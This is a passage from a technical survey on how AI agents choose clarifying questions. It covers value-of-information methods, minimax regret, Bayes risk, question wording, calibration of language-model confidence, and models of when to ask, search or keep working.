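Cohn and colleagues compare the new plan with what the old plan would be worth given the answer. Unlike subtracting what the agent expected before it asked, this gives a sensible gain for each answer. Suppose the calendar report is worth only 5 when it is the right one, while the fiscal report is still worth 10. The agent initially expects 6 from building the fiscal report. If the manager says "calendar", the agent can now expect only 5, so subtracting its earlier expectation gives −1, as if the answer had done harm. But the old plan would have produced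 a worthless fiscal report, so the answer improved the outcome by 5. The two methods give the same average over both answers, since subtracting the earlier expectation gives $0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times (-1) = 2$ and Cohn and colleagues' method gives $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 5 = 2$.

The agent then averages the gain over the possible answers and asks the question with the largest surplus over its cost $C(q)$, provided the surplus is positive:

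$$q^* = \arg\max_q \left( \mathbb{E}_o[\text{Gain}(q,o)] - C(q) \right)$$

The method is *myopic* because it values each question as if it were the last, though it counts all the reward the agent will earn afterwards.

Computing these quantities exactly is usually infeasible, so Cohn and colleagues approximate them in three ways:

- They sample possible answers from the agent's belief and average the gains.
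- They estimate a policy's expected value by sampling MDPs from the belief and averaging the policy's value in them. They found that 200 samples worked well for questions about transitions and 500 for questions about rewards.
- They find the best policy for a belief by averaging all the possible MDPs into one and solving that. This is exact if only the rewards are unknown, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. If the transitions are unknown, it is exact when the agent can never return to an earlier state, and otherwise approximate.

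Expected Myopic Gain picks the best question when the agent can ask exactly one question, in its current state, and must then choose a policy and never change it.

Cohn and colleagues tested the method in two small simulated worlds, a tree in which the agent makes two choices and a grid of nine squares where each move goes the wrong way one time in ten. In the reward version of the grid, each square's reward can be −10, −2, 0 or 1, and the agent can ask about one square. The method picks one of the two squares next to the start, because the agent has to pass through at least one of them and can choose which.

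The table shows the average reward gained by asking one question, over ten experiments with 10,000 sampled MDPs each. The "best fixed question" is the question that was best on average across an experiment's MDPs. The "all-knowing choice" is the best question for each MDP separately. Both rely on hindsight that a real agent would not have.

| World and type of question | Random question | Expected Myopic Gain | Best fixed question | All-knowing choice |
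|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, transitions | 0.0137 | 0.0202 | 0.0203 | 0.0473 |
| Tree, rewards | 0.0530 | 0.0576 | 0.0586 | 0.127 |
| Grid, transitions | 0.382 | 0.715 | 0.740 | 3.12 |
| Grid, rewards | 0.851 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 4.04 |

The method comes close to the best fixed question in every row. Some of the remaining difference is luck, because several questions were equally good in advance and the best one was picked in hindsight. The gap to 4.04 is much larger, but an agent could close it only by knowing the answer before it asked. In the last row, asking would reduce reward on average if the penalty for a question were more than 1.23. For reward questions in the tree, a random question does almost as well, so the calculation may not be worth doing.

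Expected Myopic Gain can also avoid questions that an agent guided by its own confidence would ask. Cohn and colleagues criticise an approach by Chernova and Veloso in which the agent requests a demonstration whenever it is unsure which action to take. That agent may ask even when every action leads to the same next state and any choice would do. Expected Myopic Gain gives such a question a value of 0.

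Breaking the two conditions did little harm to the choice of question in these worlds. When the agent could ask two questions about rewards in the grid, it earned 2.31 by choosing them one at a time with this method, compared with 2.13 for the best fixed pair, because it had the advantage of hearing the first answer before choosing the second question. With two questions about transitions, the fixed pair did slightly better, earning 1.25 compared with 1.17.

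The estimated value was less reliable. For transition questions in the tree, the agent calculated a gain of 0.0212, but its question added only 0.0164 when it later received one random piece of information without asking, and 0.0121 when it received two. An agent that ignores what it will learn later can therefore give up too much to ask a question, even if it picks the right question.

### Where looking one question ahead fails

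A more serious problem arises when answers are useful only in combination. Suppose an agent has to combine the sales figures of two divisions. It should add the figures as they are if both divisions close their books on the same calendar, and convert one set first if they don't. Each division is equally likely to use either of two calendars, independently of the other. Handling the figures correctly is worth 10, and handling them incorrectly is worth 0.

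Without asking, the agent can expect to earn 5. After it learns one division's calendar, the other is still equally likely to match or differ, so it still expects 5 and the first answer alone is worth 0. With both answers it earns 10, so together they are worth 5. If each question reduces its earnings by 1, asking both gains it 3. But a myopic agent considers only the first question, which would lower its expected earnings by 1, so it never asks and never reaches the point where the second question would be worth 5.

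The 2012 paper *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* gives a minimal example of the same structure, with two random bits and a third that records whether they differ. Learning either of the first two bits alone leaves the third completely uncertain, while learning both determines it. Switching from value of information to information gain therefore would not help the agent with the two divisions, as long as it measures its uncertainty about what to do with the figures.

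*Informational Substitutes* (2017) borrows terms from economics for such cases. Pieces of information are complements if each is worth more once the agent has the other, and substitutes if each is worth less. The two divisions' answers are complements, while a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes for a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella.

Observations can be complements even in a simple labelling task. In an example from Krause and Guestrin, an agent can label an item as one of two equally likely types or leave it unlabelled. A correct label is worth 1, a wrong one −3 and no label 0. Each available observation is right three times in four. After one observation, labelling is worth $0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 3 = 0$, the same as leaving the item unlabelled, so the observation adds nothing. If two observations agree, the agent can be 90 percent sure and labelling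 is worth 0.6. They agree in 10 cases out of 16, so the pair is worth 0.375.

The same thing can happen with repeated measurements of a single quantity. According to *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016), their total value can follow an S-shaped curve, in which the first few measurements add little, the next ones add more, and later ones add less again. A myopic agent may stop measuring before it reaches the ones that add more.

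Krause and Guestrin's labelling example shows that a new observation does not always add less value than the one before. If it always did, choosing observations one at a time would achieve at least about 63 percent of the best possible value for a given number of observations, according to a classic result they cite.

A myopic agent that does ask may still start with the wrong question. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a robot facing a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1 and walking away is worth 0. A mistake destroys the robot, so it acts only when it is certain. With time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because a "yes" would prove that the gap is a staircase. This test is worth 1/3. With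 time for two tests, it should first drop something and listen for it to land, although that test alone can never make it certain. The result determines which test to run next, and the plan is worth 5/12. Any plan that starts with the building check, the best single test, is still worth only 1/3.

Planning ahead solves these problems, but it can require enormous amounts of computing. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that planning a limited number of tests to identify the state of the world is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as the PSPACE-complete problems described earlier. Krause and Guestrin give efficient exact algorithms for unknowns that form a chain, such as one sensor's temperature readings over time, where each reading depends directly only on its neighbours. They show that the problem becomes intractable for slightly more complicated structures.

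A designer can settle for limited planning. Cohn and colleagues mention treating a pair of questions as a single one. The agent with two divisions would then compare a value of 5 with a cost of 2 and ask both, but an agent that fixes its pairs in advance cannot use the first answer to choose the second question. *Preference Construction* (2025) instead uses a tree search to look several questions ahead, and searches again after every answer. The search rewards reductions in uncertainty about the person's preferences, so it can still lead the agent to ask about details that change no decision.

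### Regret without probabilities

All of these calculations need a probability for each possible meaning of the task. Regan and Boutilier need only an upper and a lower bound on each reward to find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that fit the bounds, and $V_\pi(r)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ when the true reward function is $r$, this *minimax regret* is

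$$\text{MMR}(\mathcal{R}) = \min_{\pi}\, \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\, \max_{\pi'} \left[ V_{\pi'}(r) - V_{\pi}(r) \right]$$

The formula describes a game in which the agent picks a policy $\pi$, then an adversary picks the rewards $r$ and a rival policy $\pi'$ to maximize how much $\pi'$ outperforms $\pi$. No policy can beat the agent's by more than this amount, whatever the true rewards are. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses the same criterion when the transition probabilities are uncertain too.

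The agent narrows the ranges with the yes-or-no questions mentioned earlier, called *bound questions*. Each one asks whether a single reward is at least the midpoint of its current range, so either answer halves the range. A designer can rephrase the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble so that the person doesn't have to judge numbers.

For example, suppose an agent is deciding whether to add a regional breakdown to the quarterly report, and knows only that the breakdown would change the report's value by between −2 and 6. Its regret could be as high as 2 if it adds the breakdown and 6 if it leaves it out. The agent first asks whether the breakdown is worth at least 2, the midpoint of the range. If the answer is yes, it should add the breakdown, and its regret is 0 even though the true value could be anything from 2 to 6. If the answer is no, it asks whether the breakdown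 is worth at least 0, the new midpoint, and can decide from either answer. Asking about 0 first would have required only one question, so the midpoint is convenient but not always the best choice.

An MDP has many such ranges, and Regan and Boutilier compare two ways to pick one. Under the simpler rule, the agent always asks about the widest range. Under the other, called "current solution", the agent multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often it would take the action that earns that reward in the relevant state, under either its own policy or the adversary's, and asks about the reward with the largest product. If neither policy ever takes that action in that state, the agent does not ask about the reward.

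They tested both rules on 20 random MDPs, each with ten states and five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. With the current-solution rule, the agent found a nearly optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions on average, and its maximum regret reached 0 in fewer than 100. At that point, the ranges still had 67.8 percent of their original total width. The widest-range rule reduced the total width further, to 15.6 percent, but lowered regret more slowly.

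The second test involved dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to 0 after 200 questions, and the agent asked about only 12 percent of the combinations. When the agent instead planned for the worst possible rewards, a criterion called *maximin*, the same rule led it to ask about 68 percent.

Leaving so much uncertain can be a problem if the task changes. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that low regret for one set of possible policies does not generally carry over to another, whereas an accurate estimate of the person's preferences does. It also notes that Boutilier's regret-based approach bounds the regret after the questions, but gives no advance limit on how many questions the agent will need. Regan and Boutilier's procedure also assumes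 correct answers. A single mistaken answer can exclude the true reward and so invalidate the guarantee.

### Bayes risk

An agent can also calculate what it stands to lose by acting now. Doshi, Pineau and Roy (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning with Limited Reinforcement*, study an agent that does not know the transition, observation or reward parameters of its POMDP. It gives each possible model $m$ a probability $p(m)$. If $b_m$ is its belief about the current state under model $m$, and $Q_m(b_m,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then acting optimally, the *Bayes risk* of that action is its expected loss:

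$$\text{BR}(a) = \sum_m p(m)\left[ Q_m(b_m,a^*_m) - Q_m(b_m,a) \right]$$

The action $a^*_m$ is the best one under model $m$. The agent finds the action with the lowest risk and takes it if that risk is below the question cost $\xi$. Otherwise, it asks an expert whether the action is right, and keeps asking about the next best action until the expert agrees. Doshi and colleagues write the risk as a negative number, but the rule is the same.

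In the report example, the risk is $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ for the fiscal report and 6 for the calendar report, so the agent asks if the penalty for asking is less than 4. This threshold equals the value of a truthful answer, because such an answer would save the entire expected loss from acting now. The rule would overvalue an answer from the colleague who is right 80 percent of the time, which is worth only 2.

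Asking what to do also avoids the problem of the two divisions. Adding the figures as they are and converting them first each carry a risk of 5, so the agent asks an expert which is right and needs only one answer instead of two. The expert must know both calendars. Doshi and colleagues assume an expert who is always available, has seen everything the agent has, and knows the true model.

The agent cannot add up the risk over every possible model, so it uses a sample of 50 to 200. If too few plausible models remain in the sample, the agent may underestimate the risk and act when it should ask. Doshi and colleagues therefore draw new models after each task. They also allow for some disagreement between a model and the expert, since both the expert and the approximate solution of a model can be wrong.

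They compared this agent with one that learned only from its own actions and observations, and another that did not learn. The table shows how far each fell short of the optimal reward on four standard test problems, so smaller numbers are better.

| Problem | No learning | Learns without asking | Learns and asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 46.5 | 50.7 | 33.3 |
| Shuttle | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Gridworld | 33.1 | 102 | 21.4 |
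| Hallway | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

The agent that asked did best on every problem, but it was also the only one with any information about the rewards, which it inferred from the expert's advice. In the hallway problem, it initially knew so little about how its actions worked that it was still asking at almost every step after 50 attempts. It learned successfully only after the researchers told it which states could follow each action.

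## Choosing and wording the question

An agent can rank questions by their value of information, but it first needs to come up with them. If it is unsure what the manager means by "quarter", it could ask whether the manager means the fiscal quarter, ask how much a calendar-quarter report would be worth, show a draft page of each version, or write "What should the report cover?" These options differ in how much an answer can reveal and in how hard they are to answer well.

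### What each form can reveal

| Form | Example | Most that one answer can reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | "Fiscal or calendar quarter?" | One bit, with two options | The person may not know, or may mean something else |
| Bound on a reward | "Is a regional breakdown worth at least 2?" | One bit, about a single reward | People struggle to put numbers on preferences |
| Choice between two behaviours | Two draft pages side by side | One bit, about everything in which the drafts differ | The options may be too alike to judge |
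| Free text | "What should the report cover?" | No fixed limit | The person has to work out what is relevant and write it down |

The answer to a question with $k$ options can remove at most $\log_2 k$ bits of uncertainty. It removes less if the agent could already guess the answer or if the person sometimes picks the wrong option. Free text has no such limit, so the manager could describe a period that neither option covers. However, the agent then has to estimate the question's value from simulated replies.

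Robotics researchers often ask people to choose between two behaviours, because picking the better of two movements is easier than guiding a robot arm by hand. However, the choice doesn't show why the person made it. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) tested having the robot also ask people which feature of the behaviours decided their choice. With the same number of questions, the robot learned a more accurate reward function than from choices alone, even when people's answers about features were noisy.

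An agent can also ask for a demonstration. In simulations in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), demonstrations revealed a lot at first but little after that, while comparisons eventually revealed more but took more questions. The better form also depends on how reliably the person chooses. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gives a small example in which comparisons reveal more when the noisy-choice parameter $\beta$ is below about 1, and demonstrations reveal more above that. A demonstrator chooses among all possible behaviours, so a careful one conveys a lot, but a careless one can go wrong in many more ways than someone choosing between two.

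### Comparisons that people can answer

How much a comparison reveals depends largely on which two options the agent shows, as *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* (2023) points out. A common way to choose them is to maximise information gain. Let $\omega$ be the unknown reward parameters, $q$ a pair of behaviours and $y$ the person's choice. If $H$ is entropy, the information gain is

$$I(\omega; y \mid q) = H(y \mid q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[H(y \mid \omega, q)\right]$$

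The first term measures how unsure the agent is about what the person will choose. The second measures how unsure the agent would still be if it knew the person's preferences. A good question therefore has an answer that the agent cannot predict but the person can give with confidence.

Suppose the agent thinks the manager is equally likely to mean the fiscal or the calendar quarter, and it shows the manager a draft for each. If the manager always picks the draft for the right quarter, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the gain is 1 bit. If the manager picks correctly 80 percent of the time, the second term is 0.72 and the gain is 0.28 bits. If the drafts are so alike that the manager picks at random, both terms are 1 and the gain is 0.

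*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed what can happen without the second term. It examined volume removal, a popular method that selects questions whose answers should rule out as many possible reward functions as possible. In the paper's example, a robot has to learn how fast to move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. In theory, either answer halves the range, but a person can't tell the two speeds apart.

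A question about 2 and 8 metres per second is far easier to answer than one about 4.9 and 5.1, and it would divide the range at the same point if people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal. If the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the ideal, and the person follows the noisy-choice formula with $\beta = 1$, the information gain is about 0.76 bits for the easier question but only 0.007 bits for the harder one. The robot would need to ask more than a hundred of the harder questions to learn as much as it could from one easier question.

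Bıyık and colleagues also prove that a pair of identical behaviours gets the highest possible volume-removal score, because nobody can predict a choice between identical options. Volume removal had still worked in practice because computers usually settled on a reasonably good question without finding this useless one. Information gain, by contrast, gives identical options the lowest score.

Fifteen people tried both methods in two simulations, and 12 people tried them with a real robot. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each method, without knowing which method each question came from. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. Participants had ranked the relevant features beforehand to make their answers more consistent, so people without this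 preparation might find the questions harder.

Two additions make the questions less of a burden. The robot can offer "About Equal" as a third answer, which reduced the number of wrong answers in simulation. It can also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop asking when no question scores above zero. The designer then has to decide how many bits of information are worth a minute of the person's time, which is harder than comparing that minute with an improvement in the final report.

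### Using earlier teaching to choose questions

A robot often has some evidence before it asks anything, but that evidence can mislead it. Someone demonstrating how to carry a cup of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to people. If the robot gives every part of the demonstration equal weight, it may misjudge how much distance from people matters. It then uses its first questions to correct the mistake.

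Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, reduce this problem by changing the robot's belief before it asks its first question. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to a person or how upright the cup is. A test based on variance in the demonstrations identifies the features that the teaching covered poorly, and a language model identifies those that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then treats each feature in one of three ways:

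- If the demonstrations taught the feature well, the robot keeps what it learned about the weight.
- If they taught it poorly, the robot discards what it learned and starts with no preference among possible weights.
- If the feature is irrelevant, the robot assumes its weight is close to zero.

Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the poorly taught features, so a robot using the ordinary information-gain criterion picks pairs of movements that differ in those features. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on when comparing the two movements.

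Merker and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that carried a utensil near a stove or a coffee cup near a laptop. They compared the revised belief with the standard method, which starts from the demonstrations as they are. Across 20 combinations of task and poorly taught features, the revised belief gave results that were 13.0 percent better after five questions and 11.3 percent better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 percent, after four questions in the stove task, when the person had neglected both the distance to people and the direction the utensil pointed.

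When only one feature was poorly taught, telling the simulated person what to focus on helped at first, but the results got worse as the questions continued. The simulated person ignored every other feature, so the answers gave no information about how to balance distance to a person against, for example, distance to a laptop.

In a user study, 12 people answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions: with the revised belief, with explanations, with both, or with neither. The revised belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. However, participants did not significantly prefer any condition, and some disliked having to focus on a single feature. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features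 and told participants what the robot should achieve. The study therefore shows that directing questions at the right features helps people convey a known goal, but it does not test whether a robot can identify those features from a real person's demonstrations.

### Scoring questions with a language model

A language-model agent rarely has a list of numerical features to ask about. For a request such as "build the quarterly report", it can use this procedure instead:

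1. The model lists possible readings of the request and gives each one a probability.
2. It writes several candidate questions.
3. For each question, it predicts how a user would answer under each reading.
4. For each possible answer, it estimates new probabilities for the readings and the expected reward of the best action.
5. It uses these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, minus the penalty for asking.

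If the best question has a positive score, the agent asks it, updates its probabilities with the real answer and repeats the procedure; otherwise, it acts.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested this procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. To keep the number of answers small, they allowed only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and they supplied the candidate questions themselves. Their four domains were:

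- **Guessing an animal.** The agent has to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess is worth 1.
- **Medical diagnosis.** The agent has to identify one of 15 diseases from a patient's chat history, and a correct diagnosis is worth 10.
- **Flight recommendation.** The agent sees five earlier choices by a user and has to predict which of three new flights the user will prefer.
- **Online shopping.** The agent has to buy the right product after the researchers removed details such as size or colour from the request.

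The other methods asked a fixed number of questions, asked until the model's confidence passed a threshold, let the model decide when to stop, or asked nothing. The value-of-information method needed no tuning. For the methods that did, the researchers tried nine settings and used the best one for each penalty. The table shows results for Gemini-2.5-Flash on the animal and medical tasks combined.

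| Penalty per question | Best other method | Score of that method | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The largest advantage, 1.36 points, occurs at a penalty of 0.05. This is the middle of the five penalties, although Dong and colleagues describe it as a high-cost setting. Their method does worse than the best alternative at the two higher penalties. The agent asks only when it expects a question to be worth more than the penalty, so if its estimates were accurate, it should do at least as well on average as an agent that asks nothing. Its negative score in the last row suggests that it overestimated what the answers were worth.

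Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a similar procedure but let the model write questions in free text. They also tested it on household tasks where a simulated user has preferences about how the agent does the work. The agent satisfied 56 to 59 percent of these preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44 percent. It also did about 6 points better than an agent that always asked.

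Calculating a score for every candidate takes many calls to the model. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, instead trained a small model to write useful questions directly. During training, each question $q$ and answer $y$ earned a score of

$$\frac{1}{L}\left[\log P(G \mid x,q,y) - \log P(G \mid x)\right]$$

Here $G$ is the text of the user's true goal, $L$ is its length and $x$ is the conversation and work so far. The score is positive if the exchange raises the probability the model assigns to the true goal, and zero if the model doesn't ask. It can be negative if an irrelevant exchange makes the goal harder to predict. The simulated user gave information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. Otherwise, the model could have earned a high score with a vague request for more details.

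Deng and colleagues then added this model to five different agents that handled simulated retail and airline requests. They report that the average success rate rose 3.7 points, from 23.6 to 27.3 percent, with only 0.3 extra steps per task. Their separate results for the five agents imply a slightly smaller gain of 3.4 points. An untrained model with more than four times as many parameters asked twice as many questions and slightly lowered the success rate. The gain on airline tasks was 5.4 points, but with only 50 tasks, that is fewer than three extra successes per agent. The method also needs the user's true goal during training, which designers usually know only in simulations.

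### Unclear requests and hard tasks

An agent can report low confidence because the task is hard or because the request is unclear, so the simpler approach of asking whenever confidence is low can lead to unnecessary questions. A shopping agent should keep searching if it is unsure because hundreds of products resemble the one described, but it should ask if it is unsure because the user requested a shirt without giving a size.

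*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the agent report two numbers at every step. *Action confidence* is the agent's estimate of how likely its next action is to help, given its current understanding of the task. *Request uncertainty* is 0 if the request specifies everything, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they did not state, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent asks for clarification when request uncertainty is at least 0.5.

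Matsnev tested five language models on shopping and household tasks after removing details from half of the requests. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's questions that concerned unclear requests with the share of unclear requests it asked about. In household tasks, the method's average F1 score was 0.68, compared with 0.39 for agents that reported a single confidence score and 0.50 for agents that could also see their earlier confidence scores. In shopping tasks, the method scored 0.46, compared with 0.18 and 0.21.

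If half of the requests are unclear, an agent that asks about every request has an F1 score of about 0.67. The method's F1 score only matches this in household tasks and falls well short of it in shopping tasks. Accuracy is a useful second measure because the F1 score doesn't count correct decisions not to ask. The agents made the right decision about 68 percent of the time in household tasks and 49 percent in shopping tasks, while always asking would be right about half the time. The method therefore distinguishes clear from unclear requests in household tasks but not in shopping tasks.

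Estimating more kinds of uncertainty also slightly reduced the agents' success. The average success rate across all benchmarks was 28.6 percent with a single confidence score and 27.0 percent with both numbers. Matsnev found that in runs that failed only with the new method, agents often spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on the next action.

### Can the model's probabilities be trusted?

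An overconfident agent will ask too rarely. Suppose it assigns a 90 percent probability to the manager meaning the fiscal quarter, when the evidence supports only 60 percent. It will value a truthful answer at 1 instead of 4, so if asking carries a penalty of 2, it will wrongly start work without asking.

Matsnev found such overconfidence in every test of GPT-5.1's action confidence, with average gaps of 0.24 to 0.66 between stated confidence and actual success rate. The confidence scores could still help rank runs by how likely they were to fail, but Matsnev concludes that they cannot be used as probabilities without correction. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for medical diagnosis, where a correct answer was worth ten times as much.

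The same threshold for asking can also work well for one model and badly for another. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75 in household tasks, GPT-5.1's F1 score fell from 0.64 to 0.07, while DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's rose from 0.72 to 0.88. A designer who changes the model therefore has to set the threshold again.

Errors in updating can instead make an agent ask too much. Dong and colleagues add an imagined answer to the conversation and have the model estimate the probabilities again, rather than calculating them with Bayes' rule. The proof that information cannot hurt on average requires the new estimates to average to the old ones, but they may not. Suppose the agent considers asking who will read the report first, and the model raises its probability for "fiscal" from 0.6 to 0.7 after every imagined answer. The agent will then expect to earn 7 instead of 6, so it will give a useless question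 a value of 1. Errors like this could explain why agents using the method asked too much at high penalties.

A designer can check for some of these errors without knowing the true probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) argues that a model's probabilities must obey the basic laws of probability before they can count as beliefs, and tests this with questions about future events. Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, the probabilities of a set of alternatives that covers every case should add up to 1, and an event should be at least as likely as any narrower event it includes. A model can pass all three tests and still be overconfident.

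Long interactions are another problem. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' changes in belief with those that Bayes' rule would produce. The two were roughly similar at first but diverged as the interactions went on. An agent might therefore get worse at judging its questions as it asks more of them.

According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), earlier research found that asking a model for several candidate answers with probabilities, instead of one answer, makes its confidence more accurate for some models and datasets. This also makes the model less likely to start at 100 percent, which would leave no room for new evidence to raise its confidence. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have the model rate how well each interpretation fits the conversation rather than use the probabilities it assigns to words, which can change with typos and text length.

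*CLAIM* (2026) chooses a question by measuring how much several language models' answers to the request differ, instead of using stated probabilities. It groups answers with the same meaning and measures the variation among them. It repeats this with a simulated reply to each candidate question and picks the question that reduces the variation the most. This works only if the models' answers differ when a request is ambiguous. If every model interprets "quarter" as the calendar quarter, their answers will all match and no question will seem useful.

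### Questions that users can answer

The question about the cache manager's internal state, which a typical user cannot answer, comes from Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026). They studied clarification in software engineering, where automated tests can show whether an agent has solved a task. They had GPT-5 rewrite real bug reports and feature requests to leave out one to three types of information. A coding agent solved 23.7 percent of 700 of these incomplete tasks, compared with 43.8 percent when it had the full descriptions.

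To find out which omissions mattered most, they trained a model to predict success from the types of information present, then calculated each type's average contribution to the predictions. Descriptions of the error contributed most (0.183), followed by details of how to implement the solution (0.098), the expected behaviour (0.057), and external references such as linked documentation (0.036). The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is only a rough guide.

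Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the information people omit most often is not the information agents most need. Their evidence is unclear because their text and table disagree. In the text, expected behaviour was missing from 65 percent of the incomplete reports they examined and error information from 33 percent, but the table reverses these figures. If the table is right, people most often left out error information, which was also the most important type. Software versions and other details of the user's setup support the claim more clearly, since they were missing from only 3 percent of reports but had a comparatively large effect.

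They next examined questions written by GPT-5 and a smaller version of it. GPT-5 also acted as the judge, and counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer but the incomplete one did not. Answerable questions tended to have four traits:

| Trait | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for evidence the user can share | "Share the stack trace" | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
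| Asks for a precise value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| Asks for as little as possible | A ten-line script that shows the problem | A description of the entire architecture |
| Asks for something the user can do or observe | Run a test and share the output | "What would happen if you refactored?" |

The differences between the two groups were small on average. The judge's definition is also only an approximation, since real users may know things they did not write in the report, or may have forgotten where they found an error message.

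By this definition, only about 37 percent of GPT-5's questions were answerable. Asking more questions did not reliably help, because the success rate levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller model, CLARITI, to ask answerable questions about the most useful types of information. On 250 incomplete tasks, the coding agent succeeded 22.4 percent of the time without questions, 35.6 percent with GPT-5's questions and 36.8 percent with CLARITI's. CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three tasks, but it asked an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

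CLARITI's questions were no more likely than GPT-5's to be answerable, but 26 percent of them concerned the error, compared with 10 percent of GPT-5's. In one task, the documentation tool Sphinx was adding unwanted spaces to PDF files. CLARITI first asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, which a user could easily provide. One of GPT-5's questions was whether the spaces in an intermediate file were explicit characters or "TeX glue", the stretchable space that the typesetting program inserts between words.

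## Deciding when to ask, search or keep working

An agent that has found a good question still has to decide when to ask it. The manager knows whether "quarter" means the fiscal quarter, but the agent may also find the answer in last year's report in the shared folder, and it can load most of the sales data before it needs to know. *LHAW* (2026), a collection of long tasks with details removed, lists three drawbacks of asking a person: the interruption, the delay while the agent waits for a reply, and the loss of trust if it asks too often. Whether asking is worthwhile despite these drawbacks depends partly on what else the agent could do with its time.

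### Three ways to make progress

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models tasks that each lack one piece of information, called the requirement. In each time period, the agent can either search existing records for the requirement or do one unit of *independent work*, meaning work that does not depend on the requirement. The agent can also send the person a question, which takes none of its time. In each period, the person is available with probability $a$ and, if available, can answer one question. A task is complete when the agent has finished the independent work and knows the requirement.

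The requirement is in the records with probability $p$, and if it is there, each search finds it with probability $\alpha$. A search can fail because the agent overlooked the requirement or because nobody wrote it down, so every failure makes the next search less promising. After $k$ failures, the next search succeeds with probability

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

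The denominator is the probability that $k$ searches in a row fail. The numerator is the probability that all $k$ fail and the next one succeeds. If $p$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.5, the first search has a 0.25 probability of success. The next search's probability of success falls to 0.167 after one failure, 0.10 after two and 0.056 after three.

In the model, each period the task is unfinished costs $w$, each search costs $c$, sending a question costs $\kappa$ because it interrupts the person, and each answer costs $\eta$ for the person's time. The agent tries to minimise the expected total cost.

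### When to stop searching

Suppose the agent has finished its independent work and lacks only the requirement. Wang and colleagues prove that it can then decide what to do by counting failed searches. It should search until the count reaches a threshold and then ask. After asking, it should go on searching in periods when the person is unavailable, as long as

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c$$

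The left side is the expected benefit of another search. A successful search saves the person from answering and avoids the rest of the wait, which lasts $1/a$ periods on average. The expected benefit shrinks with every failure, so this rule amounts to a second threshold.

In one of their examples, $w$ and $\eta$ are 1, the person is available half the time, a search costs 0.1, $p$ is 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. An agent that has already asked should stop searching after five failures. When it should ask depends on the cost of interrupting the person:

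| Cost of sending a question ($\kappa$) | When to ask |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | At once |
| 3 | After one failed search |
| 8 | After three failed searches |
| 60 | After six failed searches |

In the last row, the agent searches more often before asking than it would while waiting for an answer, because a successful search can save the cost of asking, 60, only before the agent has asked.

### Other work and withdrawn questions

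Wang and colleagues show that an agent with plenty of other work can have more reason to ask early. In an example task, one search settles whether the requirement is in the records, and the chance that it is there is 0.5. The person is available half the time, a search costs 0.1, and the other three costs are 1. The model gives the following expected total costs.

| Situation | Search first | Ask first |
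|---|---|---|
| No independent work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| One unit of work left, no searching after asking | 3.60 | 4.00 |

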